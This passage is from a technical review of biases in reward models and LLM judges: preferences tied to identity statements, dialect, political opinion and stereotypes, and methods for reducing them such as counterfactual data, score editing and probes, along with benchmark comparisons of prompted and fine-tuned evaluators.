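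One model, built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice, compared identical answers with different openings. It chose "I am a woman" over no statement in 98.8% of cases and over "I am a man" in 90.5%. It chose "I am black" over "I am white" in 79.4%. These preferences could outweigh the content of the answers. The model's agreement with the human choice fell from its normal 79% of pairs to 61% when only the less popular answer began with "I am a woman". A model trained on human resources questions did worse than chance, at 47%, when the better answer began with "I am a man" and the worse one with "I am a woman".

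To find the source, Kumar and colleagues also prompted the base models to choose between the answers before any preference training. The models' preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", for example, while Falcon-7B preferred "hispanic". After training on the Reddit data, their preferences converged, and the models consistently favoured "woman" over "man" and tended to favour "black" over the other racial labels.

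The direction of these preferences depended on the labels. On HH-RLHF, the reward models preferred answers with no identity statement and often preferred "white" to "black", although the results for race were noisier. The answers in that dataset came from an AI system, for which "I am a woman" would be an odd thing to write. On Reddit, a personal statement may suggest relevant experience. This difference could explain why the preference for no statement reversed, but not why the models favoured one gender or race over another.

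This design separates the effects of labels and base models better than the other studies of social groups, because it varies both. There is strong evidence that the labels determine the direction of the bias, but this doesn't show that Reddit users preferred comments by women or Black people. The added statements may rarely appear in the training data. If so, the reward models must have generalized from a preference for something else, probably through associations that all the base models had learned from similar text. Bias was also measured differently at each stage, using the probability of a written verdict before training and a score afterward.

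Kumar and colleagues then added three copies of each training pair, with randomly chosen identity statements and the original label. A model trained on this data had almost no preference between genders or races and was about as accurate as before. Making the statements uninformative removed most of the preference, which supports their view that it depends on the training data.

In real use, the user is more likely than the assistant to state an identity. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a recent Skywork reward model score identical answers to prompts that differed only in the gender or race they mentioned. The answers scored higher when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person.

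Such a gap does not prove bias by itself. Demir and colleagues point out that the training loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so scores under different prompts need not share a scale. But the gap was larger for answers that a model had written for the male or white version of the prompt, which a constant difference in scores between the prompts can't explain. The reward model seems to score answers by different criteria depending on who is asking. Because only one reward model was tested, we can't tell whether this came from Skywork's labels or from the underlying Qwen3 model.

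### African American English

Dialect is a more natural signal of identity because people don't have to announce it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 preference pairs in both mainstream American English and African American English. They produced the African American English versions using grammar and pronunciation rules that speakers of the dialect had checked.

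All the reward models agreed with the original labels less often on the translated pairs, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also preferred answers in mainstream English, even when the question was in African American English. For those questions, the 17 models scored the mainstream version of an answer 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations higher than the African American English version. This preference may not always be a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of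 accuracy is harder to defend, because the user's dialect should not affect whether an assistant reveals a PIN.

The translation may account for part of both results. Speakers had rated the pronunciation rules highly for preserving meaning but only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and the translated answers contain spellings such as "uploat" for "upload". A reward model could be penalising what look like typing errors. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, six of the models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no clear difference. That test is also limited, because the tweets were not answers to anything and the models scored them with an empty prompt.

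Mire and colleagues suggest that the dialect's scarcity in preference datasets may explain some of the drop in accuracy. However, their study can't test this because the 17 models differ in base model, labels and training method. The dialect may be scarce in pretraining data too. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found that all nine base models tested were worse at predicting text in African American English than the same content in standard English. Loss was 0.56 higher per token on average for African American English, so the probability of a typical token was about 43% lower. This disadvantage exists before any preference training. Labels that favour familiar wording, as ratings in HelpSteer seem to, could add to it.

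Elle also compared the scores that ten newer reward models gave to a correct answer when only the dialect of the question changed. The effects were small, and their direction depended on the task. Scores were higher with standard English for questions about algorithms but slightly higher with African American English for logic and planning. These scores come from different prompts, so some of the differences could again be shifts in scale that don't affect which answer ranks higher. Elle trained no models and concludes that the experiments can't identify the stage at which the disparities arise.

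### Opinions and stereotypes

Many questions about values have no correct answer, but researchers can still measure whose answers an evaluator favours. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test that compares a model's answers to survey questions with the answers of 60 groups in the United States. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the test to seven reward models by having each one score every possible answer and converting the scores into percentages.

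How closely a reward model matched people's opinions depended mainly on which model was used. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, varied less, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt had little effect and did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

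The shared order could come from common features of the base models or of the labels, and the study's design doesn't show which. It could also come partly from the method. A reward model whose scores hardly differ will give every answer a similar percentage, so it will seem closest to whichever groups are most divided. Groups with more extreme political views tended to match poorly, which fits this explanation and a real difference in opinions equally well.

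The evidence on politics points more to the base model than to the labels. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that all the open reward models in its tests scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. The researchers then trained reward models from several sizes of Pythia, an open model family, using only truthfulness datasets with explicitly political content left out. Most of these also leaned left, usually more strongly in the larger models. A reward model can therefore lean left without training on labels that express people's political preferences. The lean may come from pretraining, but the truthfulness data could still contain cues associated with one side's writing.

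A reward model can favour stereotypes about some social groups and disfavour them about others. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave reward models a short context and two continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. A Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 chose the stereotype in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% about occupations, but in only 43% about race and 40% about religion. Its overall rate of 51% would look unbiased without this breakdown. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured continuations that contradicted them.

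Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and occupation. They did not test the base models before preference training, so they can't show that it reduced any stereotypes. In their analysis, the base model plays at least as large a role as the preference data. Reward models with higher benchmark scores chose fewer racial and religious stereotypes, but this relationship disappeared within families that shared a base model. Models in the same family may also share labels and release dates, so the cause is unclear.

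### What preference training dilutes, leaves and adds

In controlled experiments, base models trained on the same labels kept some of their differences over agency and communion but lost most of those over identity statements. One likely reason is that the labels bear on identity statements more often. Few preference pairs involve a choice between love and freedom, so the labels do little to change the base model's leaning. Reddit votes compare comments by people who write about themselves in different ways, and a reward model can learn from thousands of such pairs.

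If this is right, preference training should slowly weaken a value inherited from the base model when some of the training pairs involve that value, and leave it largely in place when almost none do. The Llama and Gemma results fit the first case, and Qwen's may fit the second. But the same labels had a different effect on Qwen, so the strength of the original leaning probably matters too. Preference training can also add a bias. Models that didn't share a preference between "man" and "woman" all came to favour "woman" after training.

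No study of dialect, opinions or stereotypes has trained several base models on the same labels and compared them before and after. The base models have difficulty with African American English, so the labels are unlikely to be the only source of the dialect gap, but they could have widened or narrowed it. Changing only the labels may therefore not remove a preference that came from the base model, and training a new base model on the old labels may bring the same preference back.

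## How training on human labels can remove a bias

Fine-tuning on human labels can remove a bias from an evaluator as well as add one, but the human judgments in the labels aren't always the cause. Sometimes the evaluator's format makes the bias impossible, and sometimes a developer has added examples written to counter it. This matters when deciding whether to pay for more human labels, because they won't reproduce an improvement that came from those added examples.

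### Scoring answers separately

A reward model can't favour the first of two answers because it scores each one without seeing the other. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that the first answer is preferred as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. Swapping the answers gives σ(r₂ − r₁), which is one minus that probability, so the verdict is the same in either order, whatever the labels were.

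The same protection covers other cues that are part of the comparison but not of either answer. Three of the 12 biases in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark don't apply to reward models. The first is position. The second comes from a claim that most people prefer the second answer. The third comes from the words "wait, wait, wait let me think about it" between the two answers, which can make the second look like a correction of the first.

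Scoring each answer separately prevents position bias, whether or not the evaluator was trained on human labels. A prompted judge that marks each answer out of ten on its own can't favour an answer for coming first or second, but a reward model that reads both answers together, like those of Kumar and colleagues, could. Separate scoring doesn't prevent bias related to length, tone or any other feature of a single answer.

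### Showing each pair in both orders

Most fine-tuned judges read both answers at once, so developers often include every training pair twice, once in each order. Suppose a judge's preference is the sum of q, the content advantage of the answer with the winning label, and b, a bonus for whichever answer comes first. The judge gives the winning answer a probability of σ(q + b) when it comes first and σ(q − b) when it comes second. The average loss over the two copies is

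loss = −½ [log σ(q + b) + log σ(q − b)]

With q = 1, the average loss over the two orders is 0.31 without a bonus and 0.41 with b = 1. The bonus always raises the loss in one order more than it lowers it in the other, so training pushes the bonus towards zero. This happens even when the label is wrong, because the wrongly preferred answer also appears in both positions.

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a judge on about 268,000 preference examples, with the pairs in both orders. The fine-tuned judge kept its verdict in 80% of test pairs when the order of the responses was swapped, compared with 65% for the prompted model. They describe the data as human preferences, but part of it is UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored.

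The duplicate pairs probably explain little of this gain. Park and colleagues trained a later version of the judge with and without them. On MT-Bench, the judge kept its verdict in about 88% of pairs in both cases. Adding the duplicates raised consistency from 88.5% to 91.9% on LLMBar but lowered it from 93.2% to 90.0% on a third test. The duplicates' clearest benefit was in accuracy, which rose from 76.4% to 81.4% on LLMBar.

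If the winning answer already came first in about half of the original pairs, position did not predict the winner, and ordinary training would have reduced the bonus without duplicates. A judge also becomes more consistent as it gets better at telling answers apart. In the formula, swapping the answers changes the verdict only when b is larger than q, so training can raise consistency by raising q without changing b.

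### Adding pairs in which the biased answer loses

If a bias is toward a feature of a single answer, such as a list, developers can change how often answers with that feature win in the training data. In the Skywork data, the structured answer won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer had a list. A reward model that could use only this feature would score the structured answer 0.64 points higher. For every 100 of these pairs, adding 31 in which the structured answer loses brings its win rate to 50% and its lead to zero. Adding 100 instead gives it a penalty of 0.72 points. To choose the right number, a developer needs to know how much people like the feature.

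Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained their reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. This method, called counterfactual data augmentation, has the most effect where the feature distorts the score. If the chosen answer leads by 3 points and adding jargon raises the rejected answer's score by 2, the lead shrinks to 1, and training on the pair adjusts the scores almost six times as strongly as it would without the jargon.

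The reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between their skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, where the human majority on a single pair had been close to arbitrary.

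The repair increased disagreement on the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering ones slightly less often, so training on the new pairs made them choose both less often than people did. The designed data caused both the improvements and the harm. The researchers used human votes only to measure the result, but a developer could use such votes beforehand to decide which features need correcting.

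The *OffsetBias* experiment separates the effect of designed pairs from the effect of ordinary preference data. Park and colleagues created 8,504 pairs in which the worse answer looks better. For some, GPT-4 slightly changed the user's request and answered the changed version, producing a polished answer to the wrong question. For others, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. The researchers discarded pairs as too easy if both GPT-3.5 and their first fine-tuned judge judged them correctly.

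They tested the judges on 80 cases in which the wrong answer has some misleading appeal, and presented each case in both orders. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Appeal of the wrong answer | Llama 3 8B, prompted | Fine-tuned on preference data | Designed pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 23.5% | 76.5% | 85.3% |
| Specific details, such as figures and sources | 53.6% | 92.9% | 100% |
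| Familiar facts | 58.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Continues the user's text | 79.2% | 83.3% | 95.8% |
| Answers a question inside the user's text | 41.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Invents material the user forgot to include | 61.5% | 34.6% | 92.3% |
| All cases | 51.2% | 66.3% | 85.0% |

Ordinary preference data accounted for most of the reduction in bias on length and specific details. It made the bias worse in the second-to-last row, where a user might ask for a summary without attaching the text and the right response is to request it. The designed pairs corrected this. Each row rests on only 12 to 17 cases, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

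The designed pairs may also have taught the judge a new bias. GPT-4 wrote 88% of the worse answers, so a judge could do well in training by marking down GPT-4's style, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction. A reversed bias can't explain all of the improvement, however, because the judge's agreement with human choices on MT-Bench also rose, from 73.7% to 77.9%. Some of the gain on LLMBar comes from the test's similarity to the training pairs, since part of it also uses polished answers to altered requests. When pairs of that type were left out of training, accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, while scores on the two other tests changed by less than half a point.

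Adding the same designed data to an existing reward model raised its accuracy from 41% to 82% when the wrong answer was longer, but lowered it from 92% to 58% when the wrong answer contained familiar facts.

Zhou and colleagues aimed their designed data at specific biases. For each ordinary preference pair, GPT-4o wrote extra answers with subtle errors and gave them a misleading feature, such as an enthusiastic tone or an appeal to authority. The reward model learned to score the chosen answer above all the rejected ones at once, using the loss

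loss = −log [ e^(s₀/τ) / (e^(s₀/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(sₙ/τ)) ]

Here s₀ is the score of the chosen answer, s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the rejected ones, and τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences between these scores. With one rejected answer and τ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

They then measured what share of correct verdicts became wrong when they altered the pairs to trigger a bias. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was 33.3% with a standard loss and ordinary data. The new loss alone reduced it to 30.4%, the designed answers alone to 14.4%, and the two together to 12.2%, so the designed answers accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Ordinary preference training helped more in a judge fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, where it cut the figure from 26.9% to 20.7%. Adding designed pairs lowered it to 10.8%.

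The full treatment may also have taught the reward model to penalize the added features. Afterward, the model got 75.5% of the original pairs right and 80.5% of the altered ones, whereas an evaluator that ignored the features should do equally well on both. In most of the altered pairs, the feature is in the wrong answer, so penalizing it would raise accuracy. Alternatively, the rewriting may have made the wrong answers worse in other ways. A test that puts the feature in the right answer would help distinguish these explanations.

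Zhou and colleagues' best judge was trained on one specially designed biased pair for every four ordinary pairs. When they used equal numbers of each, the judge was slightly less robust, and its accuracy on RMB, a general test, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

### Editing the score

Developers can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the output layer, which computes a score as w · h plus a constant. Here h is the list of numbers that represents the answer inside the model, and w is a list of weights. They first find a direction C in h that goes with a feature such as length, using natural differences between answers as well as rewrites that add or remove the feature. Then they replace w with

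w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C

With λ = 1, moving along C no longer changes the score, and a smaller λ removes only part of the effect. They use labelled preference pairs to choose the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, the method then picks the features that most affect the scores, without needing labels for that dataset.

Editing five reward models in this way raised their average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on a test in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. On Arena pairs in which style and the voters' choice conflict, accuracy rose from about 33% to 51%, and on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark it rose by 6.9 points. All three gains were larger than those from further fine-tuning on pairs meant to counter bias. The gains came from the rewrites and the edit, while the human labels limited the side effects.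 But the Arena test contains only such conflicting pairs, and the edited models were still right on only about half of them.

A rubric-based reward allows stricter control. Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted sum of marks for correctness, completeness and length, and a developer fits the weights to human labels. If the labels favour long answers, length will get a positive weight. If the developer requires that weight to be zero or below, the best fit will set it to zero, while the other two weights are still fitted to the labels. This constraint removes the direct reward for length, but long answers could still gain some reward through higher completeness marks if they tend to look complete.

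### Labels that draw on what the model already represents

All these repairs require a developer to know which bias to correct. Ordinary human labels could do more if a model already represents information about quality that it doesn't use in its verdicts, because training would only have to connect that information to the output. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for such information in 50 judges, 44 of them general language models and six fine-tuned for judging.

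The main test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. Averaged over both answer orders, the judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On LLMBar's easier pairs, the median judge reached 89% agreement, so the judges could do the basic task.

Mukherjee and Sitaram then recorded each judge's internal activations just before it gave its verdict. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human label from these activations, and tested it on pairs it had not seen. The judges did not change. On average, the probes agreed with the human labels 84.6% of the time.

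Picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this set, so the probe might have learned only that rule. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram statistically removed the effects of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and retrained the probes. Agreement fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On pairs with balanced lengths, a probe was right 68.4% of the time, while the verdicts were right 48.2% of the time.

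Just over half of the probe's advantage over guessing therefore remains. The true share could be higher, because removing everything that correlates with length also removes any real quality that correlates with it. It could also be lower, because the probe may use unmeasured surface features.

The results on other datasets support a similar interpretation. The table shows how often each method matched the labels. The first column gives the results for a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two answers.

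| Dataset | Length only | Judges' verdicts, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

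The probe helps most on datasets where length predicts the label, and adds little or nothing on most of the others. Mukherjee and Sitaram take this as a sign that probes help when surface features distort the judge's output. Part of the pattern must also come from the probes learning how length relates to the label in each dataset. A probe trained on one dataset usually failed on another. One trained on LLMBar scored 29 points below the judge's own verdicts on RewardBench 2.

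A probe shows that the information is present, but Mukherjee and Sitaram note that the judge may never use it. They also edited the activations of 41 judges. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text, cut position bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads cut it by about 3%. Removing the direction associated with length took a measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight reversal, but agreement with human labels stayed the same. Removing a bias is therefore not enough to make a judge accurate, because the judge still needs some other basis for choosing between answers.

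Fine-tuning changes the judge itself, and the results depended heavily on how it was done. Mukherjee and Sitaram first tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They trained LoRA and a simple probe on the same 256 human labels, using four judges and three datasets.

| Method | LLMBar, adversarial | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
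| Verdict without training | 43.7% | 54.7% | 66.7% |
| Simple probe | 77.4% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 88.1% | 53.7% | 75.3% |

LoRA did best overall, and its gain came from human labels, since nobody designed extra pairs. On the safety pairs of PKU-SafeRLHF, where length predicts almost nothing, the gain of nearly 9 points can't come from a preference for short answers. On LLMBar, part of the gain could come from that preference, because a fine-tuned judge can look unbiased on this set when it has learned the opposite bias. The judge's 88% is above the 80% that the length rule achieves, but the surface controls cover only the probes, so we don't know how much of LoRA's gain reflects better judgment.

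Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, did worse than a probe trained on the same labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned a Mistral judge with 24 billion parameters on 3,349 human labels from four datasets and tested it on 590 other pairs. Overall accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%, while the probe on the original judge reached 75.3%. The loss came from the safety pairs, where accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. On the rest, it rose slightly, from 69.0% to 71.5%.

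The same kind of safety labels helped the LoRA judges but hurt this one. One possible cause is that the training pool also contained pairs from RewardBench 2, where length almost determines the label, and a length rule learned from them would be useless on safety pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram used default settings and say that a tuned recipe might avoid the drop. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning on human labels can damage a judge, but not how often it does.

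They also tested whether better labels from a judge lead to better training. They used DPO to train separate small policies on three versions of the same answer pairs, labelled by a judge, by a probe on that judge, and by the original human annotators. Then they checked how often each policy favoured the answer that people had preferred in new pairs.

| Dataset, judge and policy size | Trained on verdicts | Trained on probe labels | Trained on human labels |
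|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Qwen judge, 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, Qwen judge, 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen judge, 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma judge, 1.5B | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen judge, 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

On LLMBar, training the smaller policy on probe labels closed about 90% of the gap between training on verdicts and training on human labels. The differences on RewardBench 2 are small, and a repeat of the last row found no difference. Human labels did best every time. But the LLMBar results come from 80 test pairs that mostly reward short answers, so the policies may have learned to prefer shorter answers as well as better ones.

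Fine-tuned evaluators can also leave information unused. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that, in nine reward models, the correlation with human labels was 0.2 to 0.3 higher for a reading from a middle layer than for the final score. Preference training had evidently not made the final score reflect everything the models represented.

### How carefully people label

If training on labels determines which of its existing distinctions a model uses, careless labels will lead it to use the wrong ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much care matters in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, while building Skywork's new generation of reward models. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and selected 26 million for training.

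People labelled a small set of pairs under strict rules. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. The researchers then trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human labels. They searched for pairs similar to the ones it got wrong and had several language models label those, with related human-labelled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The researchers curated the remaining pairs automatically, with help from a second reward model trained only on pairs that people had checked.

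They repeated the first round with different instructions to see what the human work contributed. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when people also had notes on what a good answer to that request needed, and to 74.2 with the full rules and tools. Differences between the groups of pairs used in this comparison could alone shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human labels was not a clear benefit. In a separate comparison, selection by language models alone added 0.1 points, while selection by people added 2.3.

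Human labels produced the gains in this case, but the labelers checked facts and ran code, and few preference datasets have labels made this way. The benchmarks also measure general accuracy, so the gains are not direct evidence of less bias.

RM-Bench tests this more directly by comparing pairs in which both answers have the same style with pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate one. Skywork's earlier reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 74.2% on the first kind to 49.3% on the second. The new one, built on the same base model, fell only from 95.0% to 86.5%. Most of its training labels did not come directly from people, so the improvement came from human checking and large-scale selection by models together. The base model also mattered, since a version built on Qwen3 8B with the same data fell from 85.7% to 70.1%.

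The curation also did not make these models' scores independent of length. In the audit by Fein and colleagues, the versions built on Qwen3 were among the models that gave correct answers lower scores when the answers were expanded.

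## Both kinds of evaluator tested on the same items

Several research teams have tested prompted judges and fine-tuned evaluators on the same items, with conflicting results. Large general models led in one test, small reward models led in another, and neither kind was clearly ahead in a third. Most of these tests compare evaluators that also differ in size, age and training data. The cleanest evidence comes from the few cases where both kinds started from the same model.

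### Twelve biases in one benchmark

Zhou and colleagues built the JudgeBiasBench benchmark from pairs of answers in HelpSteer3-Preference, where people had labelled the better answer in each pair. They drew 500 pairs for each of 12 biases. For seven biases about style, such as length, citations or an assertive tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. For gender and race, the researchers put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer. For the other three biases, which concern the order of the answers or the text around them, they left the answers unchanged.

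Rewriting an answer can change which of the two is better, so for the style, gender and race biases, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the two answers in each altered pair. They kept a pair only if Gemini's choice matched the original human label, which left between 291 and 397 pairs per bias. Two doctoral students then checked 100 of the remaining style pairs. They found that 95 had the intended feature and that the originally better answer was still better in 97.

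The main measure is the Bias Sensitivity Rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong once the feature is added. If a judge gets 80 of 100 original pairs right and then gets 12 of those 80 wrong, its rate is 12/80, or 15%. Zhou and colleagues exclude the pairs the judge initially got wrong, to separate bias from missing knowledge.

The table's last column gives the net loss of accuracy in percentage points, after subtracting the verdicts that changed from wrong to right.

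| Evaluator | Kind | Bias Sensitivity Rate | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 22.2% | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompted judge | 35.2% | 21.5 |
| Selene 1 Mini | Fine-tuned judge | 23.9% | 14.4 |
| JudgeLM | Fine-tuned judge | 31.6% | 10.7 |
| Prometheus 2 | Fine-tuned judge | 42.4% | 20.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Reward model | 11.4% | 2.3 |

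Zhou and colleagues conclude that general models are more robust than specialised judges. Claude's results look much better than those of JudgeLM and Prometheus, and better still when measured by net loss. Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so many of its changes had no consistent direction. Some of the corrections may come from the filter, which kept only altered pairs on which Gemini agreed with the label.

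The comparison also can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effects of model size and age. JudgeLM and Prometheus have 7 billion parameters and started from early open models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the leading models of 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older general model, had a higher rate than JudgeLM. JudgeLM's rate is hard to interpret because it got only 53% of the original pairs right. Many of its correct verdicts must have been lucky guesses, which any change to the text could turn into wrong ones.

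A further problem is that GPT-4 wrote the training labels for JudgeLM and the first version of Prometheus (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*). Weak results from these judges are therefore poor evidence about how human labels affect an evaluator.

Filtering with Gemini 2.5 Pro probably also makes some judges look more robust than they are, because the test leaves out pairs that misled Gemini and would likely mislead judges with similar weaknesses. Other large general models seem more likely than a small reward model to share Gemini's weaknesses, although Zhou and colleagues did not measure this.

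### The same model with and without preference training

The benchmark includes both Qwen3-8B as a prompted judge and a Skywork reward model trained from it. Their overall rates are not comparable because three of the 12 biases cannot affect a reward model, so the next table covers only the nine that apply to both.

| Added feature | Qwen3-8B, prompted | Reward model built on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
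| Length | 41.2% | 12.5% |
| Agreement or flattery | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Assertive tone | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| Citations and authority | 12.9% | 3.5% |
| Specific details | 12.5% | 7.8% |
| Emotional tone | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| Formatting | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Statement of gender | 21.7% | 19.0% |
| Statement of race | 29.5% | 18.0% |
| Plain average | 21.7% | 11.9% |

Preference training nearly halved the average rate across the nine biases, with the largest drop for length. It made almost no difference to formatting bias, and the difference for gender is small enough to be chance. The reward model, with 8 billion parameters, came close to Claude, a far larger general model that averages 9.0% on the same biases.

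Zhou and colleagues also report that reward models are especially vulnerable to gender and race biases. That finding covers the reward models as a group, and this pair provides no evidence that preference training caused the vulnerability. The test also compares an answer that states an identity with one that doesn't, so it can't show a preference for one gender or race over another.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Skywork's model got about 80% of the original pairs right, compared with 74% for the prompted model. When an evaluator detects a larger difference in quality, length is less likely to change its choice, even if it gives length the same weight. Skywork's public training data may also have included the human-labelled pairs behind the benchmark.

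An evaluator can also get a low rate because it penalizes a feature, since the style tests always put that feature in the worse answer. This may partly explain the low rate for length, because Skywork's model was among those that scored correct answers lower when they were expanded in the audit by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues.

In a second matched comparison, by contrast, training made the evaluator easier to mislead with an added feature, even though it became more accurate on the original pairs. Zhou and colleagues trained their own reward model from Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary preference data. It got 77% of the original pairs right, compared with about 68% for the prompted Qwen model. Its sensitivity rate on the same nine biases was 33.3%, compared with about 25% for the prompted model.

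The judge fine-tuned from the same Qwen model on the same data became less sensitive, which fits Ye and colleagues' results with planted biases. The judge and the reward model were also trained by different methods, so the difference may not come only from how they give their verdicts.

Among evaluators built on Llama 3.1 8B, bias varied widely with training. The prompted model had a rate of 31.6%, and Zhou and colleagues' reward model had 31.2%. Three public reward models had rates of 23.3%, 20.6% and 11.4%, the lowest being for the one Skywork trained on its large curated collection. The prompted model's figure includes the three extra biases, but the reward models were all tested on the same nine. Their rates differ almost threefold despite little or no difference in the starting model, so knowing that an evaluator was fine-tuned on preferences isn't enough to predict how biased it will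 be.

### Choices made by programmers at work

JudgeBiasBench adds one feature at a time, whereas real answers differ in many ways at once. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 evaluators on choices programmers made in real use. The choices came from three settings, with about 500 pairs from each. In the first, an editor offered two ways to complete a piece of code. In the second, programmers highlighted code and asked for a change. The third used coding requests from Chatbot Arena. For completions, the researchers kept only cases in which the programmer took the second suggestion, because people sometimes accept the first without reading the other.

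The judges saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the best result for each kind of judge. It counts only pairs on which the verdict stayed the same after the swap, so guessing would score 50%. The last row shows how often a majority of other people agreed with the original programmer.

| Best result | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 68.1% | 54.1% | 66.8% |
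| Fine-tuned judge | 63.3% | 56.1% | 67.4% |
| Reward model | 60.8% | 47.0% | 53.4% |
| Other people | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The best evaluator in each setting was between 6 and 18 points above chance. Claude Sonnet 4 led on completions, while fine-tuned judges led by a point or two in the other settings, which is too little to matter with so few pairs. The human figures come from only 30 pairs per setting and could easily be off by 15 points. They still suggest many of these choices depend on personal taste or on plans only the programmer knew, which would limit any evaluator.

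The two reward models in the test had only 0.4 billion and 2 billion parameters, so their poor results are weak evidence about reward models in general. Because their verdicts don't depend on the order within each pair, they even got the highest scores in two of the three settings under a stricter measure, which counts a verdict as wrong if it changes with the order. One of those scores was 47%, below the 50% expected from choosing at random once per pair.

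The order of the responses affected fine-tuned judges more than most general models. Treating unstable verdicts as wrong lowered the fine-tuned judges' accuracy by 10 to 45 points. The drop for general models was usually between 8 and 25 points, but it reached 39 for Llama 3.1 70B on chat. The two accuracy figures imply that Selene 1, the fine-tuned judge with the best chat score, gave a valid and stable verdict on only about 36% of chat pairs. GPT-5 mini gave one on about 88%, and was nearly as accurate on those pairs as Selene 1 was on its 36%. A developer who needs a verdict on most pairs would be much better off with GPT-5 mini.

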